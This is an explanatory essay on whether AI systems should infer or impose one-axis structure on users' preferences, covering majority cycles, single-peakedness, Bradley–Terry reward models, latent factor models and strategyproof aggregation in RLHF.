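# Whether AI systems should infer or impose low-dimensional structure on many users' preferences

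## Majority cycles, single-peaked preferences and reward models

An AI company that runs a chatbot for millions of people has to decide how the chatbot will answer contested questions by default. If a user asks whether the law should allow assisted dying, the chatbot could give only the facts (which countries allow it, under what conditions, and since when), set out the main arguments on each side, or give a verdict with reasons. Users disagree about which of these they want, but the default is the same for everybody, so the company needs a way to combine many people's preferences into a single choice.

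Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences. Its classic subjects are elections and committees, and some of its results date from the eighteenth century, but AI researchers have taken it up more recently. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) argues that companies that train chatbots on many people's judgments already combine preferences, in an opaque or flawed way, and should use social choice theory to decide whose judgments to collect and how to combine them.

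The step gets much easier if all the disagreement runs along one line, or axis. An axis holds the options, the users or both, and represents disagreement as a difference in position, as left and right do in politics. The three defaults above might fit on an axis from least to most committal, with each user somewhere between the two ends. It is harder to decide whether an AI system should look for an axis in its users' preferences or just assume there is one, and we start with what can happen when there isn't one.

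### Majority cycles

Call the three defaults *a* (facts only), *b* (arguments on both sides) and *c* (a verdict), and take three users.

| User | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | *a* | *b* | *c* |
| Bob | *b* | *c* | *a* |
| Carol | *c* | *a* | *b* |

Each of these rankings makes sense on its own. Alice thinks a chatbot should keep out of moral questions, so the less it adds to the facts, the better. Bob wants to hear arguments and would take a one-sided argument over none. Carol wants a straight verdict. Failing that, she prefers the bare facts to a balanced survey, which she thinks makes weak arguments look as good as strong ones.

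In pairwise comparisons, Alice and Carol prefer *a* to *b*, Alice and Bob prefer *b* to *c*, and Bob and Carol prefer *c* to *a*. Each comparison has a two-to-one majority, and together these majorities form a cycle, although nobody's own ranking does. The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, described this pattern, called a majority cycle, in 1785. An option that beats every other option in a head-to-head majority vote is called a Condorcet winner, and this group has none.

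A cycle leaves the company with no stable choice. If it picks *a*, two out of three users prefer *c*. If it picks *c*, two out of three prefer *b*, and if it picks *b*, two out of three prefer *a*. A company that repeatedly tested its current default against one challenger at a time, and switched whenever most testers preferred the challenger, would never stop switching.

The voting could stop after two rounds, as it does in committees, but then the order of the votes decides the result. If *a* faces *b* first, *a* wins and then loses to *c*. If *b* faces *c* first, the final winner is *a*, and if *a* faces *c* first, it is *b*. Whoever sets the order can therefore get any outcome they want by holding their favourite back until the last round, even if every vote is counted correctly. List, Luskin and colleagues (2013), in *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful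 Democracy*, name this kind of manipulation as one of the main reasons political theorists worry about cycles.

If three people each pick one of the six possible rankings of three options at random, 12 of the 216 combinations produce a majority cycle, or one in eighteen. List and colleagues note that under this sort of randomness the risk grows with the number of people and the number of options. Real preferences aren't random, so the risk can be far lower. Elkind, Lackner and Peters (2022), in *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice*, cite several empirical studies suggesting that cycles are rare in real elections. These findings are only partly reassuring for chatbots, because elections usually have few candidates, while a chatbot can answer a question in a practically unlimited number of ways.

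In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking, majority voting or otherwise, can meet five modest-looking conditions at once. The method must accept any combination of rankings, always return a consistent ranking, rank one option above another whenever everyone does, compare two options using only how people rank those two, and give no single person the power to dictate the result.

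According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014), Arrow came to defend the requirement of a consistent group ranking on the ground that a group's choice should not depend on the path taken to reach it, as it does when someone can rig the order of the votes.

Any way out must give up at least one of the conditions. People often drop the rule about comparing two options in isolation, which allows many familiar voting methods, but these methods can disagree with one another. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters and three options, in which the majorities again form a cycle. Borda count, which awards two points for a first place and one for a second, elects *c*. Instant runoff, which eliminates the option with the fewest first places and then recounts, elects *a*. Ranked pairs, which here discards the narrowest of the three majorities (12 votes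 to 11), elects *b*. Whoever picks the method can therefore determine the winner, as whoever ordered the votes could before.

Stanford's textbook chapter *Aggregation* presents another main way around the problem alongside relaxing that rule, which is to stop requiring the method to handle every possible combination of rankings. Some combinations may never occur, for instance if everyone's preferences are single-peaked along the axis.

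### Single-peaked preferences

In 1948 the Scottish economist Duncan Black studied votes over options that have a natural order, such as different levels of the same tax. Elkind and colleagues give the example of a politician whose favourite income tax rate is 20 per cent. It would be very odd for this politician to prefer 70 per cent to 40 per cent. We expect people to have a favourite and to like other options less the further they are from it on either side. When everyone's ranking follows this pattern along one shared order of the options, the group has single-peaked preferences. They are called single-peaked because a graph of how much a person likes each option, arranged in that order, has one peak.

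With three options in the order *a*, *b*, *c*, there are six possible rankings (best first), and four of them fit:

- *a*, *b*, *c*
- *b*, *a*, *c*
- *b*, *c*, *a*
- *c*, *b*, *a*

The two rankings that do not fit are *a*, *c*, *b* and *c*, *a*, *b*. Both put the middle option last, which creates a valley at *b*. The share of rankings that fit a given order falls quickly as options are added, from 8 of 24 with four options to 16 of 120 with five.

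Preferences can be single-peaked even if people disagree about which end of the axis is better. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of the three bears, Papa wants the porridge as hot as possible, Mama wants it as cold as possible, and Baby wants it warm. Their preferences are single-peaked because they agree that temperature is what matters, though they agree on nothing else. List and colleagues call this meta-agreement and think that discussion can help to produce it. The axis doesn't need a scale either, because the definition compares only options on the same side of a person's favourite. Baby likes hot porridge better than cold, but his preferences would still be single-peaked if he liked cold better than hot.

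Single-peakedness matters when one shared order fits the whole preference profile, which is the list of everyone's rankings. It means little for one person alone, because any single ranking fits some order, such as the ranking itself.

Alice, Bob and Carol fail this test. Carol ranks *c*, *a*, *b*, so her preferences have a valley at *b* on the axis from facts to verdict. Rearranging the options doesn't help, because nobody with single-peaked preferences ranks the middle of three options last. Alice ranks *c* last, Bob ranks *a* last and Carol ranks *b* last, so whichever option is in the middle, one of them ranks it last.

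Black showed that if the number of people is odd, nobody's ranking contains ties, and the profile is single-peaked, then the majority preference is transitive. This means that if majorities prefer *x* to *y* and *y* to *z*, a majority also prefers *x* to *z*. Under the same conditions, there is a Condorcet winner, which is the favourite of the median person, the one in the middle when everybody lines up along the axis by their favourite option.

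The median person's favourite, *m*, wins a majority vote against any option to its left. Everyone whose favourite is *m* or further right prefers *m*, because it is either their favourite or lies between their favourite and the other option. These people are more than half the group. By the same argument, *m* beats any option to its right, with support from everyone whose favourite is *m* or further left.

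To see why there are no cycles lower down the ranking either, notice that any two majorities of the same group have at least one member in common. Suppose one majority preferred *a* to *b* and another preferred *c* to *a*. Somebody would belong to both, and would therefore rank *c*, *a*, *b*, with the middle option last. Nobody with single-peaked preferences on this axis does that. (A cycle in the opposite direction would need somebody who ranks *a*, *c*, *b*, which has the same fault.)

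Carol is that person in the example, and a small change in her ranking would remove the cycle. If she preferred the two-sided survey (*b*) to the bare facts (*a*), her ranking would be *c*, *b*, *a*. Bob and Carol would then prefer *b* to *a*, and Alice and Bob would prefer *b* to *c*. The winner would therefore be *b*, which is the favourite of Bob, the median user.

If the number of people is even, however, the two people in the middle may have different favourites. Elkind and colleagues explain that there is then no single winner, because those two favourites and any options between them tie with one another, and no majority prefers any other option to them. Single-peaked preferences guarantee that there is no majority cycle, but cycles can also be absent without them. If three users out of five rank the options *a*, *b*, *c*, they win every vote whatever the other two think, so there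 is no cycle even if the five share no axis. The absence of cycles in a dataset is therefore poor evidence that the people in it share an axis.

No population of millions will fit one order exactly, so List and colleagues measure how close a group comes by finding the largest share of its members whose rankings all fit a common order. In their simulated votes over three options, a Condorcet winner existed more often when this share was larger.

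### How human feedback trains a chatbot

AI companies shape much of a chatbot's behavior through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the basic version in three steps: train a language model that can follow users' questions, collect people's preferences between outputs and fit a reward model to them, and then train the language model to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly.

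OpenAI's InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, is the standard early example. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) hired about 40 contractors to write examples of good answers, which they used to fine-tune GPT-3, a language model that had only learned to continue text. The contractors then ranked alternative outputs for each of some 33,000 prompts. The researchers trained a reward model on these rankings to predict which of two outputs a contractor would prefer, and used its scores to train the fine-tuned model further on 31,000 prompts that no human had labelled.

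Contractors preferred the outputs of the largest InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data liked the outputs about as much. But Ouyang and colleagues wrote that the procedure fits the model to the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly their contractors and themselves, and that its performance where people disagree needed more study.

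Lambert describes RLHF as now one part of a larger set of techniques, which also includes training on example answers and training on tasks whose results a computer can check, such as mathematics. A computer can't check how a model should talk about assisted dying, so questions like that still rely on human preferences or a substitute for them. One substitute is a written list of principles that an AI model uses to compare outputs. Conitzer and colleagues point out that somebody still has to decide whose views go into the list.

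Most reward models rest on a formula called the Bradley–Terry model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, write it in a form close to this:

$$P_x(y \succ y') = \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

Here *x* is the prompt, and *y* and *y′* are two possible outputs. The sign ≻ means "preferred to", so the left-hand side is the probability that a person picked at random prefers *y* to *y′* as an answer to *x*. The reward model is *r*, and *r*(*x*, *y*) is the single number it assigns to output *y*. The function σ, the logistic function, converts any difference *t* between two scores into a probability between 0 and 1, and *e* is the constant 2.718…

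If two outputs have the same score, the formula gives each an even chance of being preferred. With a lead of one point, the higher-scoring output is expected to be preferred by about 73 per cent of people, and with a lead of three points, by about 95 per cent. Adding ten to every score would not change these percentages, because they depend only on the difference between scores.

To fit the model, developers adjust *r* to make the recorded comparisons as probable as possible. Each comparison carries a penalty of log(1 + *e*<sup>−*d*</sup>), where *d* is the score of the output the person chose minus the score of the one they rejected. The penalty is about 0.13 when *d* is 2 and about 2.13 when *d* is −2. Minimizing the total penalty raises the scores of commonly chosen outputs and lowers the others. The formula has no variable for who is judging, so it treats disagreement between people as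 noise around one common score.

In the last step, the developers train the chatbot to earn a high average score, minus a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with. The weight of this penalty strongly affects how often the chatbot gives the more popular answer. Suppose the starting model gives two answers equally often, and one scores half a point higher, which corresponds to about 62 per cent of people preferring it. In Halpern and colleagues' idealised solution, the odds between the answers shift by a factor of *e*<sup>β*d*</sup>, where *d* is now the difference in score and β is larger when the penalty is lighter. The chatbot gives the favoured answer 62 per cent of the time when β is 1, and more than 99 per cent of the time when β is 10.

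A reward score is also an axis, but it ranks outputs from worse to better for everybody, so it can't represent people with different favourites. It can't represent majority cycles either, because if A scores higher than B and B scores higher than C, A must score higher than C. If we fit the Bradley–Terry model to the preferences of Alice, Bob and Carol, all three defaults get the same score by symmetry. The model then predicts an even split on each pair, but the actual split is two to one.

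Where a single axis fits people's preferences, there is a winner that no majority wants to overturn. List and colleagues add that one can offer this winner to everybody as a compromise, since it sits in the middle of a line they all recognise. A single score is also simple to train on, and Halpern and colleagues grant that it has succeeded on tasks where the people judging largely agree. On contested questions, however, they argue that combining conflicting judgments into one score fixes the trade-offs between people's values and hides how it fixed them. Critics object that one axis gets its stability and simplicity by discarding part of what people want. On the axis from facts to verdict, for example, Carol counts as someone who wants commitment, and the natural compromise to offer her is *b*, the answer she likes least.

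## What "low-dimensional" can mean, and how inferring differs from imposing

A description of many people's preferences is low-dimensional if it uses only a few numbers for each person or option. A reward score and the axis from facts to verdict both qualify, and people might call either "one-dimensional", but they rest on very different assumptions about the users.

### One score, one axis or a few axes

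If every output has one score, everybody shares one ranking. *PAL* (Chen, Rege and colleagues, 2024) points out that the Bradley–Terry model assumes this, which is why it has to treat disagreement as noise.

When users differ along one axis, two people can rank the outputs in opposite ways without either making a mistake. Of the three defaults, Alice prefers *a* (facts only) to *b* (arguments on both sides), and *b* to *c* (a verdict). Suppose a new user, Dan, has the reverse ranking. Both rankings are single-peaked on the axis from facts to verdict, with Alice at one end and Dan at the other. No single set of scores can reproduce both, because *a* would have to score higher than *c* for Alice and lower for Dan. A Bradley–Terry model would again score all three defaults equally. It would therefore predict an even split on every comparison, which matches the two users' pooled choices but not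 either user's own.

Assuming one score is therefore stronger than assuming one axis. If everybody shared a ranking, we could lay the options out in that order and everybody's peak would be at the same end. Any group that fits one score therefore also fits one axis, but Alice and Dan show that the reverse doesn't hold.

With a few axes, each user is represented by a short list of coordinates, like a point on a map. In the simplest version, people prefer the options nearest to them. Majority cycles can still occur. For example, suppose *a*, *b* and *c* are the corners of an equilateral triangle. Alice is near *a*, slightly towards *b*; Bob is near *b*, slightly towards *c*; and Carol is near *c*, slightly towards *a*. Ranking the corners by distance from each person gives the three rankings that formed the cycle, so a stable winner isn't guaranteed even with only two axes.

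Elkind and colleagues give a short proof that the rankings of *n* people always fit on a map with *n* dimensions, because each person can have their own axis. If there are *m* options, *m* − 1 dimensions are always enough. So the claim that a million users' preferences fit on a certain number of axes is only interesting if that number is small compared with the number of users and options.

### How a latent factor model works

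Developers rarely know anybody's position in advance. A latent factor model estimates positions from ratings alone, and recommender systems have long used one to guess what each user will like. Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, study the version behind Community Notes, the crowdsourced fact-checking system on the social network X. With one axis, the predicted rating by user *u* of item *n* is

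$$\hat r(u,n) = \mu + i_u + i_n + f_u f_n$$

The general level *μ* is the same for all ratings. The user term *i<sub>u</sub>* is higher for people who rate everything generously, and the item term *i<sub>n</sub>* is higher for items that appeal to people anywhere on the axis. The user's position on the axis is *f<sub>u</sub>* and the item's is *f<sub>n</sub>*. Their product is positive if both are on the same side of zero and negative if they are on opposite sides.

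Suppose ratings run from 0 to 1, the general level is 0.5, and Alice and Dan are slightly generous, with user terms of 0.1. A well-written answer has an item term of 0.1 and leans towards a verdict, with a position of 0.4. If Alice's position is −0.5, the product of her position and the answer's is −0.2, and her predicted rating is 0.5. If Dan's position is +0.5, the product is +0.2, and his predicted rating is 0.9.

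To fit the model, a computer starts with small random positions, compares the predictions with the real ratings, and repeatedly adjusts all the numbers to reduce the squared errors. A penalty on large values keeps the positions of users with few ratings close to zero, so that two or three ratings can't produce an extreme position. People who rate the same items alike end up with similar positions, although the model is given no description of the items.

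The model's rank is the number of coordinates it gives each user and item. At rank zero there are no coordinates, and *μ* and *i<sub>u</sub>* are the same for every item a user sees, so only the item term affects the order. Every user then has the same ranking, as if each output had a single score. Rank one adds an axis along which users can disagree. Rank two adds a second axis, so two users who agree on the first can still rank items differently.

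The axis in a rank-one model is not quite the single-peaked axis of the previous section. A user prefers item *n* to item *m* when

$$i_n - i_m + f_u\,(f_n - f_m) > 0$$

The left-hand side either rises or falls steadily along the axis, so it changes sign at most once. For any two items, then, the people who prefer one of them are all on one side of some point on the axis. Elkind and colleagues call such preferences single-crossing. Unlike single-peakedness, which is defined by an ordering of the options, single-crossing is defined by an ordering of the people. It rules out majority cycles, and if the number of people is odd, the majority's ranking is the median person's entire ranking.

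Carol, who likes the middle option least, can share a single-crossing axis with Alice and Dan. She falls between them, and a low item term for *b* accounts for her ranking it last. Carol is then the median user, so the majority ranking is the same as hers (*c*, *a*, *b*). But no rank-one model can represent Alice, Bob and Carol together, because their majority preferences form a cycle.

Rank one can have yet another meaning in reward models that allow for differences between users. *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) compares two models that give each output several scores and each user a set of weights on those scores. LoRe, an existing method, doesn't allow negative weights, so with only one score, all users must rank outputs the same way. The paper's own model does allow them, so one user can like exactly what another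 dislikes. In a test on 60 artificial users with planted disagreements, LoRe at rank one predicted 51 per cent of new choices, about the same as chance, while the model with signed weights predicted 89 per cent. But even that model could not represent Bob at rank one, because without a separate item term it allows only one ranking and its exact reverse.

### The rotation problem

The ratings determine how users and items lie relative to one another, but at rank two or more they don't determine where to draw the axes. Suppose users differ in how long and how warm they like a chatbot's answers to be. One analyst draws an axis for length and another for warmth. A second analyst can rotate both axes by 45 degrees, so that one runs from short and cold to long and warm and the other from short and warm to long and cold, and still predict exactly the same ratings.

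This works because the model uses positions only through the sum of products *f<sub>u</sub>* · *f<sub>n</sub>*, which depends on how far the two points are from zero and on the angle between them. Rotating users and items together changes neither. For example, a user at (1, 0) and an item at (0.6, 0.8) give 0.6. After a quarter turn they are at (0, 1) and (−0.8, 0.6), and still give 0.6. The usual penalty depends only on distances from zero, so it doesn't favor one rotation over another either. At rank one no rotation is possible, but we can still swap the two ends of the axis.

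Andreou and Sirivianos choose the rotation by convention, turning the axes until the first axis accounts for as much of the variation between items as possible. This makes results easy to compare between runs, but the convention is not evidence that people think in terms of those axes.

Psychologists have argued since the early days of intelligence testing about whether to believe in factors that can be rotated at will. An analyst might, for example, rotate two hidden factors behind exam results until one looks like linguistic ability and the other like mathematical ability. Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, defend the practice under certain conditions. If people's positions on the true axes are independent and follow bell curves of equal width, the cloud of points is round, so no rotation fits better than another. If the positions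 are independent but most people sit near zero and a few lie far out, the cloud has streaks, and a standard method called Varimax can line the axes up with them. This answers the critics where the conditions hold, but independence is a strong assumption for opinions, which tend to be correlated.

Fixing the rotation doesn't determine each individual's position. *Perspectives on Latent Factor Indeterminacy and its Implications for Data Representation* (Peeters, 2026) traces the problem to Wilson's review of Charles Spearman's 1927 book on general intelligence, which noted that more than one set of hidden values could serve as Spearman's factor. Each test result reflects something specific to that test as well as the common factor, so there are always more hidden quantities than test results. The ambiguity shrinks as the number of tests grows. By the same reasoning, a user who has rated five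 answers has a much less definite position than one who has rated five hundred.

Someone also has to interpret each axis, usually by looking at which items lie at each end. Eldagla and colleagues tried to automate this. They had a language model write pairs of texts that differed in one named quality, such as confidence or repetition. The average difference between the reward model's encodings of the paired texts gave a direction to compare with the fitted one. But the label an axis gets can depend on which model writes the texts. When a second language model wrote texts from identical prompts for six of the qualities, the two models' directions for the same quality had an average similarity of 0.67, on a scale where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. For repetition the similarity was slightly negative (−0.25), so the two directions had little in common, although both sets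 of texts looked correct.

### Inferring and imposing

Inferring structure means using the data to determine whether there are any axes and how many are needed. Imposing it means fixing the number of axes, or their meaning, in advance. One way to tell them apart is to check whether different ratings could have changed the answer. Systems often infer some parts of the structure and impose others.

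In Community Notes, X inferred users' positions but imposed the number of axes. According to *Community Notes by X*, the algorithm found the left-right political spectrum without anyone programming it in. But X fixed the rank, or number of axes, at one "to avoid overfitting", which means learning accidents of the current ratings that don't carry over to new ones. That's a reasonable concern, especially with a small dataset, and X expects to raise the rank as the data grow. With the rank fixed at one, though, no ratings could have produced a second axis.

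Penalising large values can also protect a model against overfitting, without limiting its rank. In Eldagla and colleagues' tests on real users' choices, LoRe at higher ranks reproduced 99.5 per cent of its training comparisons but predicted only 61 per cent of new ones. Their model, which penalises large values more effectively, predicted about 67 per cent of new comparisons whether it had one axis or twenty.

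A developer can instead hide some of the ratings, fit the model at several ranks to the rest, and see which rank best predicts the hidden ones. Andreou and Sirivianos kept a second axis for Community Notes on these grounds and left out a third that added little. The number of axes then depends on the data, and it could have been zero. Predicting hidden ratings is much better evidence for an axis than the share of variation it accounts for. When Andreou and Sirivianos shuffled the ratings at random, the second axis still accounted for half the variation but predicted nothing. I would call this inference, though the developer still picks the form of the model, the ranks to try, and how large an improvement has to be to count.

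Many designers specify the axes themselves. Chen and colleagues criticise methods that score outputs on helpfulness and harmlessness, for instance, because the designer has decided both how many axes there are and what they mean (a later section discusses the power this gives designers). Chen and colleagues instead represent each user as a mixture of typical users learned from the data, though someone still has to choose how many typical users there are.

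Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) present a more difficult case in *From Weights to Words*. They had a language model list reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condense those reasons into a set number of named axes. They used ten axes for moral dilemmas, including one from public to private. They ran experiments with about 450 people on moral dilemmas and about 450 on films. Models restricted to the named axes predicted people's held-out choices better than models restricted to random axes. Participants could also see and correct what the system had inferred about them, which improved the predictions further.

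These axes count as imposed because their number and meaning were fixed before any participant made a choice. The held-out test shows that they are useful, which most designers haven't shown for theirs, but a different list might have done as well or better. The corrections are a check on where the system places somebody, but they change that person's position on the listed axes and don't add new ones.

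Whether an interface with a single scale imposes a one-dimensional structure depends on what people rate. Community Notes users rate only how helpful a note is, with three possible answers, yet Andreou and Sirivianos recovered two axes, because the pattern of a person's answers across many notes holds more information than any one answer. If users instead place themselves on the scale, say with a slider from "just the facts" to "tell me what you think", each supplies one number, and no analysis can find a second axis in it. Carol could only drag the slider towards the verdict, which would not reveal that she prefers bare facts to a balanced survey.

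Instructions to raters can have a similar effect. Chen and colleagues argue that some preference datasets rely on rubrics so rigid that they "wash away heterogeneity". If a company tells all its raters to reward short answers, a single score may well be enough to model their ratings, but their agreement would come from the company's instructions.

### Shared and individual decisions

The same latent factor model can serve two different purposes. A recommender system uses it to give each user the items closest to their own position. Community Notes uses it to find notes that people on both sides rate as helpful, because a published note appears for everyone.

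A shared decision sets a single output or rule for everybody, such as a country's tax rate, the thermostat setting in a shared house, or a chatbot's default answer on assisted dying. People who disagree can't all have their favourite, so the group needs a way to choose one option. A median winner is valuable because no majority wants to replace it.

If the decision can vary from user to user, the users don't need to vote on one answer. Alice can have the facts, Bob the arguments and Carol her verdict, even though their majorities form a cycle. Giving all three the median answer would needlessly make two of them worse off. An axis can still help, but only by making preferences easier to predict. In Chen and colleagues' method, the system learns the typical users once and then needs only a few comparisons from a new user to estimate which mixture of those typical users matches the new one.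 If a second axis improves those predictions, the developer can add it without worrying about cycles.

Sometimes the technology forces users to share a decision that they could have made separately. Users could easily have answers of different lengths, but a company that trains one chatbot on one reward score and offers no settings has chosen a length for all of them. Calling the median length a fair compromise would be a poor defence of that choice, since users need a compromise only because of how the company built the system.

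## The case for one axis: stability, honest reporting and less data

The main argument for using one axis is about shared decisions, and it has five steps:

1. Some decisions must be the same for everybody.
2. If majorities form a cycle, a shared decision is arbitrary, because it depends on the order of the votes or the choice of voting method.
3. Preferences that are single-peaked on one axis never form a cycle.
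4. The median outcome on that axis is a fair compromise.
5. So an AI system that serves many people should look for an axis in their preferences and use it.

On a single axis, people also have no reason to misreport what they want, and a system needs fewer answers from each person to learn it.

### The argument from stability

Even a company that wants one policy for everybody can offer a short menu, which reduces the number of decisions that users have to share. *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2026) describes how to choose a small set of outputs so that, on average, people like their favourite in the set as much as possible. But a chatbot must still say something to a new user it knows nothing about.

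There is some theoretical reason to worry about cycles in the remaining decisions. When options differ along two or more axes, a Condorcet winner usually exists only if people's favourites balance almost perfectly around one point, with each person who wants to move away from it in one direction matched by another who wants to move the opposite way. Without this balance, a cycle can run through the entire set of options.

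Barbaro and Kurella (2025), in *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, recount this theory and test it on surveys from 253 national elections in 59 countries. Respondents had rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale, and the researchers turned the ratings into rankings. A cycle left no winner in only one of the 41 presidential elections (Peru in 2011) and in none of the 212 parliamentary ones. The Peruvian cycle disappeared when they reweighted the sample to correct for under-represented groups. Across all 8,099 sets of three options, they found five cycles.

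Cycles are rare because few people rank the ideologically middle option last, not because voters' preferences fit a single axis. Barbaro and Kurella estimated that voters' ratings needed three dimensions in 49 per cent of elections and two in another 34 per cent. Strict single-peakedness also fails in large samples, since almost every possible ranking appears at least once.

In the 2017 Dutch election, for example, voters placed D66 between the conservative VVD and the green party GroenLinks. Respondents preferred D66 to the VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD to GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Even with these narrow margins, creating a cycle would take about 16 extra respondents who all ranked GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Only about 5 per cent of the sample had that ranking.

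The evidence from ranked ballots is similar. Todd and Volić (2026), in *BallotRank*, found a Condorcet winner in 99.6 per cent of 538 American elections and 98.7 per cent of 1,070 Scottish ones. Cycles do occur, as in Oakland's 2022 school director election, where Hutchinson beat Resnick, Resnick beat Manigo and Manigo beat Hutchinson in head-to-head comparisons. But *Ranked Choice Bedlam in a 2022 Oakland School Director Election* (2023) mentions only one earlier case among hundreds of ranked-choice elections.

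An option that beats all others is less common outside politics. Todd and Volić found one in only 73.6 per cent of 22,309 internet polls, although they counted ties as having no winner. *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections* (2022) covers a wider collection that includes sports results and rankings of cities. Such an option existed in 86 per cent of the whole collection, but in only 37 per cent of the city rankings. In another 28 per cent of the city rankings, the best option tied with at least one rival, leaving about a third with no winner of either kind.

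Chatbot answers may be more like cities than like parties. Voters know roughly where a party stands from left to right, but two answers can differ in length, tone, accuracy and politics. There are also far more possible answers than parties. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that if at least three people rank the answers at random, the chance that some answers form a cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of answers grows. But real people don't rank at random, and a cycle among three poor answers does no harm if some other answer beats them all. The election data therefore weaken the case for an axis, but they don't settle it for chatbots.

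Some theorists welcome cycles. Barbaro and Kurella cite the political scientist Nicholas Miller, who argued in 1983 that cycles can protect minorities from the tyranny of the majority. If every winning coalition can break up, today's losers have a chance next time. This argument is weaker when a company sets a default once and rarely reconsiders it.

A company can also pick a Condorcet winner without an axis. It counts the head-to-head results, takes the option that beats all the others if there is one, and uses a further rule only when there is a cycle. Todd and Volić's BallotRank does this with a version of PageRank, the web page ranking algorithm. Every option starts with an equal share of points and repeatedly passes them to the options that beat it, in proportion to the margins, while keeping a portion that depends on its own wins. The points collect at a Condorcet winner because no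 other option beats it. But the count needs people's preferences between every pair of options, and a chatbot has too many possible answers for that. A system can predict the missing comparisons from one axis, but it can also predict them from two or three.

Whether the median is a good compromise depends on how opinion is spread. D66 was the Condorcet winner in the Netherlands in 2010, 2017 and 2021 with 7, 12 and 15 per cent of the vote, so a party that few people put first can still be acceptable to most. But when a majority sits at one end of the axis, the median is just what that majority wants. Suppose that 60 per cent of users rank the three defaults *a*, *b*, *c* and 40 per cent rank them *b*, *c*, *a*. (Barbaro and Kurella use the same pattern to illustrate how majority voting ignores strength of feeling.) Both rankings are single-peaked, and the median user's favourite is *a*, which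 40 per cent of users like least. Everybody ranks *b* first or second, and a Borda count would elect it.

The last step of the argument is the weakest, because an axis guarantees stability only if people's preferences fit it. A company that merely assumes an axis loses that guarantee and may not notice. If it asks Alice, Bob and Carol only for their favourite point between facts and verdict, the median is *b*, and the company would announce a stable compromise even though Alice and Carol both prefer *a* to *b*. So the argument is a good reason to check for an axis, but a reason to use one only if people's full rankings come close to fitting it.

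### Why the median rewards honesty

A shared decision can tempt people to exaggerate. Suppose five users say where a chatbot's default should lie on a scale from 0 (facts only) to 10 (a firm verdict), and each wants the default as close as possible to their own position. Their true positions are 2, 3, 4, 7 and 9. The company could set the default at the mean or the median of the reported positions.

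| The user at 7 reports | All five reports in order | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 (the truth) | 2, 3, 4, 7, 9 | 5.0 | 4 |
| 10 | 2, 3, 4, 9, 10 | 5.6 | 4 |
| 0 | 0, 2, 3, 4, 9 | 3.6 | 3 |

If the user at 7 claims to be at 10, the mean rises from 5 to 5.6, which is closer to what they want. The median stays at 4, because it depends only on how many reports lie on either side of it, and this user's report was already above it. They can move the median only by reporting a number below 4, which moves it further from 7. The same reasoning applies in reverse to the users at 2 and 3, and the median is already where the user at 4 wants it.

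With the mean, the others would exaggerate too. Once everyone had adjusted to everyone else's reports, the users at 2, 3 and 4 would report 0 and the users at 7 and 9 would report 10. The mean would then be 4, and no user could get a result they liked better by changing only their own report. But the company would think its users were two camps of extremists.

A rule is strategyproof if nobody can get a better outcome by misreporting their preferences, whatever the others report. In the 1970s Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved that a voting rule that doesn't use chance, accepts every possible ranking and can elect any of three or more options is strategyproof only if one person dictates the result. Single-peaked preferences make other strategyproof rules possible, because the rule no longer has to accept every ranking.

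In 1980 the French economist Hervé Moulin described which rules for choosing a point on one axis give people no reason to lie. He considered rules that use only people's favourite points, treat everyone alike, and never pick a point if another would suit somebody better and nobody worse. With *n* people, the strategyproof rules of this kind are exactly those that take the median of the real votes and up to *n* − 1 fixed extra votes, known as phantoms. In the example, two phantoms at 10 would raise the outcome from 4 to 7, and two at 0 would lower it to 3. The users would still have no reason to lie, but whoever sets the phantoms can favour either end of the axis.

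The result fails for people whose preferences aren't single-peaked. If Carol truthfully reports *c*, the median of the three reports is *b*, the answer she likes least. If she pretends to want the bare facts, the median becomes *a*, which she prefers.

### Strategic raters in AI training

People who rate AI outputs usually compare them rather than state a position on a scale, and the system infers what they want across many features at once. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies whether raters can still gain by misreporting. In its model, each rater has a weight for every feature, and an output's value to that rater is the weighted sum of its features. Training aims for the highest average value.

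One of their examples has two raters and two features, which we can call directness and warmth. The first rater cares only about directness and the second only about warmth, each with a weight of 1. Output A scores 0.5 on both features, while output B scores 0.75 on directness and 0 on warmth. If both raters are honest, A has a total value of 1 and B has 0.75, so training picks A. If the first rater instead answers as if warmth were bad, with a weight of −1, the two weights for warmth cancel out and training picks B. The first rater's value rises from 0.5 to 0.75, and the second rater's falls from 0.5 to 0.

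A single rater who misreports can do far more damage than this. Suppose every rater but one gets a lot of value from output A, the last rater gets very little value from output B, and B scores very highly on a feature nobody cares about. If the last rater claims to care enormously about that feature, B wins and the average value drops almost to zero. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove this for Pessimistic Social Welfare, a research method that estimates each rater's weights and maximises the total value. They note that ordinary RLHF, which works like a Borda count, can also reward misreporting.

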